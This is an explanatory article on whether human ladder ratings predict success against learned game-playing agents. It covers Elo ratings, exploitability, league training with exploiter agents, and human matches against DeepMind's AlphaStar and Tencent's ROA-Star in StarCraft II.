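# Does skill on human game ladders carry over to beating learned game-playing agents?

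## Ratings, exploits and exploitability

A learned game-playing agent is a program that learns to play by training on games between people, games against itself, or both, rather than following hand-written rules. Since the mid-2010s, such agents have beaten leading human players at Go, poker, StarCraft II and Dota 2. Some of the same programs have also lost to odd or very simple play, occasionally by people well below professional level. A person's rank among human players predicts their results against other people fairly well. These losses make it unclear whether rank also predicts results against learned agents, whose training is quite different from human practice. The evidence comes from scattered matches, public trials and experiments in about ten games.

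### Ladders and the Elo formula

Online competitive games usually run a ladder: an automatic ranking that gives every player a number, pairs players whose numbers are close, and moves the number up after a win and down after a loss. The number is the player's rating. Many rating systems descend from a formula that the physicist Arpad Elo worked out for chess. If player A has rating $R_a$ and player B has rating $R_b$, then A's expected score is

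$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_b - R_a)/400}}$$

In a game without draws, the expected score is A's chance of winning. If A leads by 200 points, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5. Ten to that power is about 0.316, and 1/(1 + 0.316) is about 0.76, so the formula predicts that A wins about 76% of the games. A lead of 400 points gives about 91%.

After each game the system changes the player's rating from $R_a$ to $R_a + K(S - E)$, where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $E$ is the predicted score, and $K$ sets the size of the step. With $K$ at 32, a common choice, the favourite in the example gains about 8 points for a win and drops about 24 for a loss. The rating stops drifting once the player wins about as often as the formula predicts.

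StarCraft II, a war game in which two players gather resources and build armies in real time, rates players by matchmaking rating (MMR). *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) describes MMR as similar to Elo, with a range of roughly 0 to 7,000. About 22% of players have an MMR above 3,500. In the vast majority of ladder games, the two players have similar MMRs.

Programs can have ratings too, as AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent, did on the human ladder. Mathieu and colleagues also rated a set of StarCraft II programs from games among the programs, fixing the game's own "very hard" computer opponent at 1,000. There the formula fits nicely. An agent with a rating of 1,171 should beat the computer opponent 73% of the time, and it won 75%; one at 1,578 should win about 97%, and it won 95%. (The ratings came partly from those same games, so this is a check of fit and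 not a forecast.)

### What a single number assumes

The formula uses only the gap between two ratings. It does not account for styles, openings, habits or the possibility that B is awkward for A in particular. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) state the assumption exactly in *On the Limitations of Elo*: the logarithms of the odds must add up, which means the odds themselves must multiply. If A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, the formula predicts that A beats C at 9 to 1, regardless of how A and C actually fare against each other.

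Rock-paper-scissors violates this. Suppose one player always throws rock, another always throws paper and a third always throws scissors. Each player wins every game against one opponent and loses every game against the other, so Elo gives all three the same rating and predicts a 50% win rate for every pairing, when the true rate is always 0% or 100%. Game theorists call a game non-transitive when it contains a cycle like this, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

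A single rating per player can rank players misleadingly even when there is no cycle in who beats whom. Bertrand and colleagues construct a family of three-player games in which player 1 narrowly beats both of the others, while player 2 beats player 3 by a wide margin. If player 1 wins 55% of games against each opponent, player 2 wins 95% against player 3, and each pair plays 100 games, then player 1 collects 110 wins and player 2 collects 140. When everyone plays everyone equally often, the fitted Elo ratings follow total wins, so player 2 is rated highest despite losing to player 1 more often than not. A high rating can therefore reflect how consistently someone beats weaker players, which may not be the skill needed against one very strong opponent.

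People's games apparently don't depart very far from the assumption. Bertrand and colleagues looked at 4.7 million chess games from strong players on the website Lichess and 1.7 million tournament games of StarCraft II. For chess, once they kept only pairs of players who had met more than 80 times, their method recovered a fully transitive game. StarCraft II looked less transitive, even among pairs with more than 200 games, but still mostly transitive. They pooled each player's results across the game's three playable races, which could hide some cycles.

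Cycles are also hard to detect in ladder data. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) points out that most pairs of players in a large data set never meet, which makes even weak forms of transitivity hard to test. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that when a game is not transitive, the estimated ratings depend on who plays whom.

An invented example shows how much can hide in an average. An agent plays 100 games against five people:

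| Opponent | Rating | Games | Agent's wins | Agent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2,400 | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| Ben | 2,200 | 25 | 24 | 96% |
| Chloe | 2,000 | 25 | 24 | 96% |
| Dev | 1,800 | 25 | 25 | 100% |
| Eli | 1,400 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| All | | 100 | 90 | 90% |

The agent wins 90% of its games but has lost all five against Eli, the weakest player in the room. If the five people's ratings are held fixed, the rating that best fits the agent's results is about 2,555, well above Ana's. Against an agent with that rating, the formula gives Eli about one win in 770 games. Eli is using an exploit, which is a way of playing that beats one particular agent far more often than the player's general strength would predict. It would not help him against Ana, who nearly always beats him even though she loses to the agent.

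If Eli plays another 95 games and wins them all, the agent's fitted rating falls from about 2,555 to about 1,630, although the agent plays exactly as it did before. Hamilton and colleagues prove this effect in general. An agent's ladder rating depends on which opponents the matchmaker happened to supply, so it is weak evidence that no player like Eli exists.

### Best response and exploitability

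Game theory describes how badly an agent could do by considering the strongest strategy against it. The agent is assumed to be frozen, meaning that it no longer learns and plays the same strategy, possibly a randomised one, in every game. The strategy that scores highest against this frozen agent is called the best response to it. A best response need not be good play in general. For example, always throwing paper is the best response to someone who always throws rock, but it does badly against an opponent who notices the pattern.

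The benchmark for comparison is an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, equilibrium play guarantees a certain average result against any opponent at all. That result is the value of the game, $v^*$. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write the shortfall of a strategy $\pi$ as

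$$\delta(\pi) = v^* - v(\pi, b(\pi))$$

where $b(\pi)$ is the best response to $\pi$ and $v(\pi, b(\pi))$ is what $\pi$ earns on average against it. Exploitability is this shortfall averaged over the seats of the game. For any number of players, and with $u_i$ for player $i$'s average payoff, the usual formula is

$$e(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\max_{\pi'_i} u_i(\pi'_i, \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi)\right]$$

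Here $\pi$ lists every player's strategy, and $\pi_{-i}$ lists every strategy except player $i$'s. Each bracket is the most that player $i$ could gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. The total is zero exactly when $\pi$ is an equilibrium.

In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the equilibrium is to throw each hand a third of the time, and the value of the game is 0. Against someone who throws rock half the time and the other two hands a quarter each, paper wins 50% of the time, loses 25% and ties 25%. That is an average gain of 0.25, so this person's shortfall is 0.25. For someone who always throws rock, the shortfall is 1, the maximum. Equilibrium play is safe, but it leaves other people's mistakes largely unpunished. The equilibrium player averages 0 against both of these opponents.

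*Local Updates, Global Learning (LUGL)* (Milec, Samothrakis and colleagues, 2026) points out that a higher rating is better, whereas a lower exploitability is better. Its exploitability formula omits the division by the number of players, so in a two-player game it gives the same agent a figure twice as large as the formula above does. Exploitability figures from different papers can be compared directly only if their formulas treat this division the same way.

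The two measures can disagree badly. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent for 100,000 games of Liar's Dice, a small bluffing game in which they could compute the best response exactly. Summed over both seats, the agent's shortfall was 1.58, slightly worse than the 1.56 of a player who picks moves at random. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that, in games with hidden information, tests against a fixed set of opponents can reward brittle agents, which exploit those opponents' particular flaws but remain open to a counter-strategy.

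Exact exploitability is infeasible to compute for nearly every game that people care about, because finding the best response means going through the whole tree of possible play. Timbers and colleagues call the calculation barely feasible for the smallest poker game that professionals play, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points. Go has approximately $10^{170}$. Researchers therefore look for a good response instead of the best one. They freeze the agent and train a second program, an adversary or exploiter, whose only goal is to beat it. Because the frozen agent is part of the adversary's environment, any standard method of learning by trial and error can be used. The adversary's winnings give a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, since the true best response does at least as well. A successful search therefore shows that the agent can be exploited, but a failed one is only weak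 evidence that it can't. The adversaries in *Approximate Exploitability* could also consult the frozen agent's own move probabilities while planning, which no human opponent can do.

People can also search for an agent's weaknesses. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained an adversary against their agent for the board game Diplomacy and also invited two leading players to play copies of it repeatedly. The agent already had a good average against ordinary website players, but they tested it further because a population adapts. If a strong agent becomes a common opponent, people start to look for what beats it, and its average from before then is a poor guide to its later results. Repeated play, here meaning many games by one person against the same frozen agent, matters a great deal for the comparison with human rank,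 because a weakness that takes forty games to find will not show up in a best-of-five match, however strong the professional.

When only a handful of opponents are available, the practical substitute for exploitability is the worst-case win rate, which is the agent's win rate against whichever tested opponent does best against it. For the invented agent above it is 0%, because the agent never beats Eli. Mathieu and colleagues call this quantity "robustness" and report it for their StarCraft II programs against seven fixed opponents. (Their printed formula subtracts the minimum win rate from one, but the published scores only make sense as the minimum itself.) The finished version of AlphaStar scores 100%. But the best of the seven opponents had a rating of 1,578 against AlphaStar's 2,968, so the score doesn't show that other opponents couldn't beat it.

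### The spinning top

Whether Eli is a realistic character depends on how the strategies of a real game relate to each other. The best-known account of this is *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, by Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020). They represent all possible ways of playing a game as a solid body. Height is overall strength, and the width at each height is how much strategies of that strength beat each other in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. They hypothesize that for real games the body looks like a spinning top, with a narrow tip, a broad middle and a narrow foot, and they prove that a wide class of games has this shape. Near the tip there are few cycles, and results depend mostly on skill. In the middle there are many half-good strategies, each with its own weaknesses, and they beat each other in cycles.

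Researchers use Nash clustering to see the shape in data. It starts from a table of results among many strategies and finds the equilibrium, the mixture of strategies that no other strategy in the table beats on average. The strategies in that mixture form the top layer. The procedure then removes them, finds the equilibrium of what remains, and repeats until no strategies are left. If a layer has only one strategy, it is the clear best at that level, while the strategies in a large layer beat one another in many cycles.

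Human games seem to fit this shape. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) puts the widest part of the top for chess at ratings between about 1,300 and 1,700, the range of ordinary club players. *JiangJun* (2023) finds a similar top in Xiangqi (Chinese chess) games from an online platform.

If this picture holds for matches between people and learned agents, an agent near the tip should lose only to opponents who are also near the tip, so human rank should matter and simple tricks should fail. An agent in the broad middle should have many opponents who reliably beat it despite being no better overall. Neither case allows for Eli, who is rated a thousand points below the agent. Nash clustering of the invented table puts the agent, Ana and Eli in the top layer, assuming the five people's results against each other follow the Elo formula. One reliable exploit is enough to put a 1,400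 player in the same layer as the champion, so the agent's average is a poor measure of its height.

The spinning-top data cannot show whether such cases are rare, because the tables contain only the strategies that somebody thought to include. Czarnecki and colleagues had to use very small boards for some games and a sample of agents for others, and their StarCraft II data describe the programs from AlphaStar's own training, not the game as a whole. Such a sample leaves out bizarre strategies that no strong player or training run would produce. The researchers do suggest that algorithms may suffer more from cycles than humans do, and they mention the exploits that people found in OpenAI Five, a Dota 2 program.

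### Two expectations and three kinds of win

There are good reasons to expect strong human players to do better against learned agents. Carrying out a counter-strategy takes skill. In a fast game, the player must give the right commands in time. In a slow one, the player must avoid losing in some ordinary way before the counter-strategy works, against a program that punishes ordinary mistakes better than most people do. Finding a counter-strategy also takes judgement, because someone has to notice that the agent made a mistake and that the mistake is repeatable. Ladder rank measures both execution and judgement, though imperfectly. And because games between people are mostly transitive, rank has usually carried over from one opponent to the next.

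The contrary expectation starts from how agents learn. Training covers strong, normal play best and strange play least. The programs in *AlphaStar Unplugged* are a clear case, since they learned only from records of human games. Of nearly 5 million available ladder games Mathieu and colleagues kept about 1.4 million, those of players above 3,500 MMR, and one agent had a final round of training solely on games that players above 6,200 had won. With something like $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, the records leave most situations untouched. Self-play, in which an agent practises against current or past copies of itself, adds a great many games, but they are games against the sort of opponent the agent already is. On this view a top professional attacks the program where its preparation is deepest. Rank may then matter little, and what counts is whether a player happens to leave the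 familiar part of the game in the right direction. (Strange is not the same as weak, of course. Most bad moves are just bad, and a strong agent that has never seen them will usually still win.)

Both expectations can be partly right, and a score alone is often not enough to tell them apart, because "a human beat the program" can describe three different events.

A player may beat an agent with the same kind of play that beats other people. If so, the win rate should rise steadily with rank, the wins should vary as normal games do, and the player should do about as well in the first game as in the tenth.

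A player may also win by discovering an exploit. Typically, the player loses and experiments for a while, then wins a run of similar games with moves that would fail against a competent person. A highly ranked player's judgement could help in finding an exploit, but so could patience, so the number of games played against the same frozen agent matters as much as who the player is. The results of professionals who get five games are therefore not directly comparable with those of amateurs who get five hundred.

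Finally, the player may win with an exploit learned from the person who found it or from studying an adversary program's games. The weakness had then already been found, perhaps with a great deal of computing power, so the win is no evidence that a person of that rank would have found it unaided. It does show how much skill the exploit takes to carry out. If a middling amateur can learn it in an afternoon and win most games, carrying it out was not the hard part. But if only professionals can make it work, there is a stronger case that rank matters than the exploit's existence alone would suggest.

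## AlphaStar: the StarCraft II ladder and the exhibition matches

A StarCraft II player starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources. The player can spend those resources on more workers, on buildings that produce soldiers, or on research that makes the soldiers better. An early army can kill an opponent who has invested in growth, but a player who survives the early minutes with more workers will usually have the larger army later. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings, so they have to scout, which means sending something out to see what the opponent is making. A typical game takes about ten minutes, and a player who loses every building loses the game. Each side picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which play so differently that professionals tend to specialise in one.

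No single strategy in StarCraft II beats all the others, so the cycles described in the previous section can easily arise. DeepMind, which is owned by Google, built AlphaStar to play the game. The agent learned first by imitating human games and then by playing against other agents. It played humans in private matches in December 2018, on the public ladder in the summer of 2019 and at a games convention that November.

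### Ten wins over two professionals

DeepMind kept the December matches secret until a broadcast on 24 January 2019. Its announcement that day, *AlphaStar* (2019), describes Dario "TLO" Wünsch as a top professional Zerg player. He had to play Protoss, because AlphaStar could play only Protoss against Protoss. Even with this second race, he was at Grandmaster level, the highest league on the ladder. AlphaStar beat him 5–0. After another week of training, it also won 5–0 against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a Protoss specialist whom DeepMind ranked among the ten strongest Protoss players. All ten games were played on one map, in what Synced (2019) called a relatively old version of the game.

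MaNa was a better Protoss player than TLO and scored no better, but he also faced stronger agents. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, a close analysis of the replays, notes that the agents that beat MaNa had won 94% of their training games against the ones that beat TLO. The two scores therefore don't show how a stronger and a weaker human compare against the same agents.

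The exhibition matches also give very little information about adaptation. DeepMind drew each match's agents from the equilibrium mixture of its training population, without replacement, so neither player ever met the same agent twice. In The Escapist's *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II*, the game developer Shamus Young writes that a player would often notice a weakness during a game, lose anyway, and feel that he could have won a second game against that agent, but the next game brought a different agent with a different plan. In an ordinary best-of-five between people, a player in game four has already seen three games of his opponent's habits.

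MaNa said afterwards that he had realised how much of his play relied on forcing mistakes and exploiting human reactions. If he was right, he was a top-ten player partly because he knew how people play, and that knowledge may help much less against a program.

### MaNa's win in the live game

MaNa won an eleventh game, played live during the January broadcast, against a new prototype that had trained for seven days. The prototype had to move a camera around the map, as people do, while the earlier agents had seen everything visible to their units across the whole map at once. *Have Hope, Humanity* (Newcomb, 2019) gave the professionals' combined record as one win in eleven.

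MaNa used a Warp Prism, a flying transport, to drop a few heavy ground units at the edge of AlphaStar's base. AlphaStar's army, which was crossing the map, turned round to deal with them. Before it arrived, MaNa picked his units up and flew them out of reach. When the army set off again, the transport came back, and the army turned round again. A competent human would have left some defenders at home or built one Phoenix, a fighter that can shoot down a transport. AlphaStar sent Oracles, which cannot shoot at anything in the air. While AlphaStar's army walked back and forth, MaNa built a stronger army, then attacked and won.

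Dropping units into an opponent's base is standard play and works against people too, but a strong human would not keep falling for it in the same way. MaNa's win therefore began as ordinary good play and became close to an exploit once he noticed mid-game that the agent's army always came back. The skill behind his rank probably helped him survive long enough to see the pattern and know how to use the time it gave him. But this was one game, and nobody else played the same agent.

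The prototype's handicaps may account for much of the loss. AI Impacts suspected that the camera and the short training mattered most. The agent had to remember what was happening off screen, and it seemed to avoid splitting its forces. AI Impacts did not rule out that AlphaStar agents generally had flaws that any skilled player could find within a few games. DeepMind reported that its camera version had reached more than 7,000 MMR on an internal leaderboard, almost level with a version that saw the whole map. If that was the agent MaNa beat, or one close to it, the weakness was not apparent from its rating, which was at the very top of the human scale.

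### Speed and precision

StarCraft players measure speed in actions per minute (APM). In the first ten games, played in December, AlphaStar averaged 277 APM, MaNa 390 and TLO 678, and AlphaStar took 350 milliseconds on average to react. Many players thought AlphaStar had won these games through speed, but DeepMind concluded that it had won through better decisions. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was high because of keyboard settings that repeat commands rapidly, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

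An average also doesn't show when the actions happen. AI Impacts divided the replays into five-second windows. In the second game against MaNa, his fastest window ran at 615 APM and AlphaStar's at 495, but MaNa reached his peak early in the game, flicking between his workers and his main building while little was happening. AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, where every action was an exact order to a unit. In fifteen games between professionals, many of them picked for their speed, players in combat mostly peaked at 200 to 350 APM, and none clearly got above 400 to 450. AlphaStar averaged more than 400 APM for five seconds of combat fourteen times, and in every game it won against MaNa it had at least one burst of nearly 500 or more.

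Bursts like these can decide battles. A player with perfect control can pull back each injured unit just before it dies, and so come out of an even fight with most of their army intact. Young describes AlphaStar winning a battle uphill, through a narrow passage, with a smaller force of inferior units. An agent that fights this well can make poor strategic choices and still beat a top professional, so the ten wins are weak evidence that its strategy had no flaws.

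DeepMind responded by tightening the limits before the ladder test. The new cap was 22 actions in any five seconds (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*). Each of these actions can register as up to three on the game's own counter, according to DeepMind's October 2019 post *AlphaStar* (separate from the January announcement). The cap is therefore 264 actions a minute by DeepMind's count and up to 792 by the game's. Moving the camera also counts towards the cap. The agent had a delay of about 110 milliseconds between seeing and acting, and it chose in advance when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later.

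On the ladder, the Terran agent averaged 183 effective actions a minute against 174 for human players, with a maximum of 571 against 873. The comparison of maximums makes the agent look slightly more restrained than it was, because people can hold down a key to repeat a command, which is presumably how Zerg players reached 4,166. AI Impacts looked at replays from suspected AlphaStar accounts and found peaks of at most 380 actions a minute, outside combat, which is better evidence that the new cap worked.

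TLO, by then a co-author of the Nature paper, wrote that AlphaStar's control was excellent but no longer felt superhuman, and that the agent did not always notice everything when he did several things at once. AlphaStar still had some advantages over a player with a mouse, such as being able to select any set of units anywhere on the map, but Vinyals and colleagues say it did not seem to use them.

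The researchers also retrained smaller versions of the agent under different speed caps. Halving the cap hardly changed the agent's rating against a set of test agents (1,536 compared with 1,540), and removing it lowered the rating to 1,392. They suggest that a faster agent spends its training refining unit control instead of learning a variety of strategies. Since the opponents were all programs, the experiment doesn't show how much speed helped AlphaStar against MaNa.

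### League training

The obvious way to train such an agent is plain self-play, in which it always plays its current self, but it can forget how to beat earlier strategies. An agent that prefers rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, without improving. Fictitious self-play, an older method, avoids this cycle by having the agent play a uniform mixture of all its past versions, but it wastes most of the games on old versions that the agent beats nearly every time.

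DeepMind trained AlphaStar through league training, a form of self-play among many agents, some of which exist only to find the weaknesses of others. Before the league began, Vinyals and colleagues trained one network for each race to imitate human players, using 971,000 replays of players above 3,500 MMR. They then refined the networks on 16,000 games that players above 6,200 MMR had won. These networks averaged 3,699 MMR on the ladder, better than 84% of players.

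Twelve agents then started from copies of these networks and continued training: three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters, divided equally among the races. The system periodically saved a frozen copy of each agent, which stayed in the league as an opponent. After 44 days the league held almost 900 frozen copies.

**Main agents** are the ones that DeepMind wanted to keep. They spend 35% of their games on self-play and 50% on frozen opponents from the whole league. They spend the remaining 15% on older main agents that they can no longer beat and on past main exploiters. The matchmaking favours opponents that cause trouble. If the learner currently beats frozen opponent $B$ with probability $x_B$, it meets $B$ with probability

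$$P(B) = \frac{(1 - x_B)^p}{\sum_C (1 - x_C)^p}$$

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents $C$, and a larger $p$ concentrates the games on the hardest ones. Suppose $p$ is 2 and the learner beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. The weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the learner plays about 1% of these games against the first, 28% against the second and 71% against the third. An opponent that it always beats gets no games at all. A strategy that works against the main agent therefore keeps coming back until the main agent can deal with it, even if only one opponent in 900 uses it. Under a uniform mixture, the main agent could ignore that one opponent and hardly lower its average.

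**Main exploiters** train only to beat the main agents. They are adversaries in the sense of the previous section, except that their target keeps learning. A new exploiter loses nearly every game and learns very little from these losses, so while its chance of winning is below 20%, it plays about half its games against earlier copies of the main agents. These opponents are weighted by $x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the exploiter's chance of winning, which favours opponents near its own level. Once the exploiter beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reaches a time limit, the system saves it and resets it to the human-imitating network. It may then find a different weakness.

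**League exploiters** look for strategies that no agent in the league can counter. They play frozen opponents from the whole league, favoring the hard ones. The system saves a league exploiter when it beats every opponent in more than 70% of games or reaches a time limit, and the exploiter then has a 25% chance of being reset. No main exploiters train against league exploiters, whose strategies don't have to be sound in general.

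Vinyals and colleagues counted the rock-paper-scissors cycles in the league, requiring a win rate of at least 70% at each step. About 3,000,000 cycles included at least one exploiter, while only about 200 involved only main agents. In the spinning-top model, the main agents had reached a narrow part with few cycles, surrounded by a very wide layer of specialists.

TLO showed a Rock Paper Shotgun reporter a game in which AlphaStar left a planned gap in a defensive wall of buildings and plugged it with one unit. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led the project, attributed this to ordinary reinforcement learning and "especially" to the exploiters, which quickly took advantage of flaws in a wall.

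The search has a limit, though. Every exploiter starts as an imitation of human play, and training penalises agents for drifting away from human-like choices. Without this, Vinyals and colleagues found, the agents barely learned to play. But it also means that the exploiters look mostly in the neighbourhood of what people above 3,500 MMR already do. (ROA-Star, a later StarCraft II agent, keeps the league but changes its exploiters.)

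### High rating, poor worst case

Even without exploiters, the choice of training opponents affects rating and robustness differently. Vinyals and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove or swap one part of a system to see what it contributes. They simplified the training to main agents only, on one map, with Protoss against Protoss. For each method, they measured the agent's Elo against a fixed set of test agents and its lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

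| Opponents during training | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, weighted towards the hard ones | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current self only (plain self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half weighted past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced an agent rated 376 points above the one from fictitious self-play. (The paper's Elo formula uses $e$ where the chess formula uses 10, so this gap predicts a win rate of about 72%, not 90%.) But the higher-rated agent's lowest win rate against its earlier versions was 46% on average, compared with 69% for the other agent. Someone choosing by rating alone would therefore pick the agent that was more vulnerable to one of its earlier versions.

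The last row shows that a designer can have both. Adding main exploiters to that mixture raised the Elo to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Part of this gain may come from the test itself, since the test agents included twenty league exploiters from the full training run. To measure how exploitable a whole league is, the researchers also had the trained populations play one another, with each side choosing its best mixture of agents. The score rose from 6% with main agents alone to 35% with main exploiters and 62% with both kinds of exploiter.

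All of these opponents are programs, and the past versions are related to the agent. A lowest win rate of 71% against them is less impressive than it sounds, because it doesn't measure how the agent performs against unrelated opponents.

### The anonymous ladder test

People provided that outside test in the summer of 2019, when DeepMind entered AlphaStar on the European ladder, which ranked about 90,000 players. It played only those who had agreed to take part, which most had, and it played under anonymous accounts so that nobody knew which opponent was the program. Human-imitating versions played 30 games per race and half-trained versions played 60. The final agents played another 30 per race, with these results:

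| AlphaStar's race | MMR | Won against Protoss | Won against Terran | Won against Zerg | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 | 25 of 30 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 | 18 of 30 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 | 18 of 30 |

Vinyals and colleagues rated the final agents above 99.8% of ranked players, at Grandmaster level with all three races. A rating based on thirty games is imprecise. Under the rating model supplied by Blizzard, the game's publisher, the standard error is about 130 to 155 points for each race, and larger for single match-ups.

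The same model gives a rough estimate of the opponents' ratings. It predicts that a player with rating $r$ beats one with rating $r_i$ with probability $\Phi((r - r_i)/568)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An agent rated 6,275 that wins 25 of 30 games must therefore have faced opponents rated around 5,700. The Terran and Zerg results imply opponents at roughly 5,900 and 5,700. Players at these ratings are in about the top 0.3% of the ladder, and Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* says the final version frequently faced professionals.

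Vinyals and colleagues plot the rating of each opponent who beat AlphaStar and each who lost to it, but they don't name the players. They also compare AlphaStar's win rate at each rating gap with the rating model's prediction. The two match closely, as they do for human players rated above 6,000. This is the most direct evidence from StarCraft II that ladder rank carries over to games against a learned agent. Under the model, a player rated 500 points below AlphaStar should win about 19% of games, and a player with the same rating should win half. AlphaStar's 29 losses fit that pattern, so exploits aren't needed to explain them.

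But the test was blind, so players had no reason to look for an exploit. They believed they faced an unknown human and played accordingly. The matchmaker chose the opponents, so nobody could ask for a rematch and try a second idea. Fifty games into the test of the half-trained agents, some players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, and the replays showed actions that would be very hard for a person. To protect the agents' anonymity, DeepMind stopped that test at 60 games, while the ratings were still rising, and spread the final agents' games over several accounts.

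That was a sensible way to measure average strength, but Vinyals and colleagues state that the conditions "do not directly measure" AlphaStar's "susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

### How AlphaStar lost

DeepMind released the replays of all its ladder games, and players had already shared dozens of suspected AlphaStar games over the summer. The games show superb mechanics and some odd habits. AI Impacts lists agents that trapped themselves in their base with their own buildings and agents that crowded an army into a dangerous bottleneck to reach one well-placed enemy unit. Others kept following a plan that had plainly stopped working. Viewers also complained that the agents scouted little and rarely changed their army in response to what the opponent was building. Raza "RazerBlader" Sekha, a professional player, pointed to a game that AlphaStar lost to an unorthodox army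 of only air units.

These complaints are related. An agent that does not look at what the opponent is making has to rely on a plan that works against most strategies, and league training rewards plans that work against most strategies in the league. All-air armies may have been too rare there for AlphaStar to learn to counter them. Dave Churchill, a researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland who works on game-playing programs, told Scientific American that AlphaStar remained vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before. The Register's *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* drew the same conclusion.

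The cannon rush is an obvious trick to try on such an agent. A Protoss player sends a worker to the enemy base in the first minutes and builds Photon Cannons, which are defensive towers, close enough to shoot at the enemy's buildings. It is risky because a prompt defence defeats it. According to DeepMind's January post, agents early in the first league favoured this kind of rush and gave it up as training went on, presumably because other agents had learned to stop it. For the later league, Vinyals and colleagues held out 17 strategies as a test, including a cannon rush, and trained separate agents to follow them. The share of these strategies that the main agents beat rose steadily over the 44 days. The paper doesn't give a separate result for the cannon rush, and neither it nor DeepMind's posts mention AlphaStar losing a ladder game to one. The claim that crude early rushes defeated AlphaStar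 is therefore much less well supported than the claims about drops and poor adaptation.

At least one player beat AlphaStar without knowing that his opponent was a program. Lowko, a Dutch player and commentator, beat an AlphaStar account during a live stream. Near the end he noticed that his opponent was lifting its buildings into the air, as Terran players can, although the game was already lost. It had also flown workers into his base to attack his units. He had good reason to think he had beaten a program only after he saw the replay, which showed strange behaviour throughout. He can't have been using an exploit he knew about, so his win counts as ordinary play.

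MaNa, who had found a weakness in January, said in October that the new limits made the games compelling but that he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses "as a pro". He didn't say how often he could win by exploiting them, and DeepMind reported no rematch.

### BlizzCon and Serral

In early November 2019, people could finally play AlphaStar knowing it was their opponent. *Take That, Humans!* reports that visitors to BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention, stood in line for a game and mostly lost. No published figures break these games down by the visitors' rank or by how often each visitor played.

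One of the convention players was Joona "Serral" Sotala, a Finnish Zerg player and the 2018 world champion. The account of his games is second-hand, from a thread about AlphaStar on the StarCraft forum TL.net (franzji, 2019). One poster cites tweets by TLO that AlphaStar won 4–1, Zerg against Zerg. Another adds that Serral could not use his own equipment or set up his hotkeys, and a third seems to think that Protoss was involved.

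The score is strange if the ladder ratings are right. A human rated 7,000, near the top of the scale, should beat an agent rated 5,835 about 98% of the time. Even if AlphaStar's Zerg agent played at a 6,500 level against other Zergs, as its six games of that kind suggested, the human should win about four games in five. Either the unfamiliar keyboard badly hurt Serral's play, or the convention agent was much stronger than the one on the ladder, or his ladder skill helped him less against AlphaStar than against people. Five games on borrowed equipment can't show which explanation is right.

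The poster who mentioned Protoss had a much lower opinion of the ladder agents. He wrote that AlphaStar struggled against attacks from several directions and that, once lured into a trap, it kept falling for the same one. He guaranteed that he could crush it with "cheese", players' term for risky surprise strategies such as the cannon rush. He cited the public replays as evidence but offered no games of his own. His claim fits MaNa's live win, but testing it would require one person to play many games against one frozen agent, and DeepMind published no such series. Scientific American reported in October 2019 that the company considered its StarCraft II challenge complete.

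## ROA-Star: twenty-game series against StarCraft II professionals

A team at the Chinese company Tencent later ran the repeated-play test that DeepMind had not run. Huang, Wu and colleagues presented their agent, ROA-Star, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. Three Protoss professionals each played 20 games against it, and the researchers encouraged them to look for weaknesses.

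ROA-Star trained on Protoss-versus-Protoss games on a single map. In 50 days, its main agent learned from about $4.4 \times 10^{10}$ game steps, less than a quarter of AlphaStar's number. Most of the changes to the training are meant to make the exploiters more effective.

### Why the exploiters stopped working

Huang and colleagues built a smaller copy of AlphaStar's league to study it. Late in training, the copy's exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent, and an exploiter that never wins gives the main agent nothing to learn from. The main agent kept improving while the exploiters kept restarting, so each new exploiter faced a stronger opponent than the last one had. It also had to search a huge space of strategies with a reward only for winning.

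Another Tencent team had a similar problem. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) also copied AlphaStar's league on a smaller scale, with Zerg against Zerg. In several runs, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks. Han and colleagues also note that in DeepMind's own results, the main exploiters rarely caught up with the main agent as training went on.

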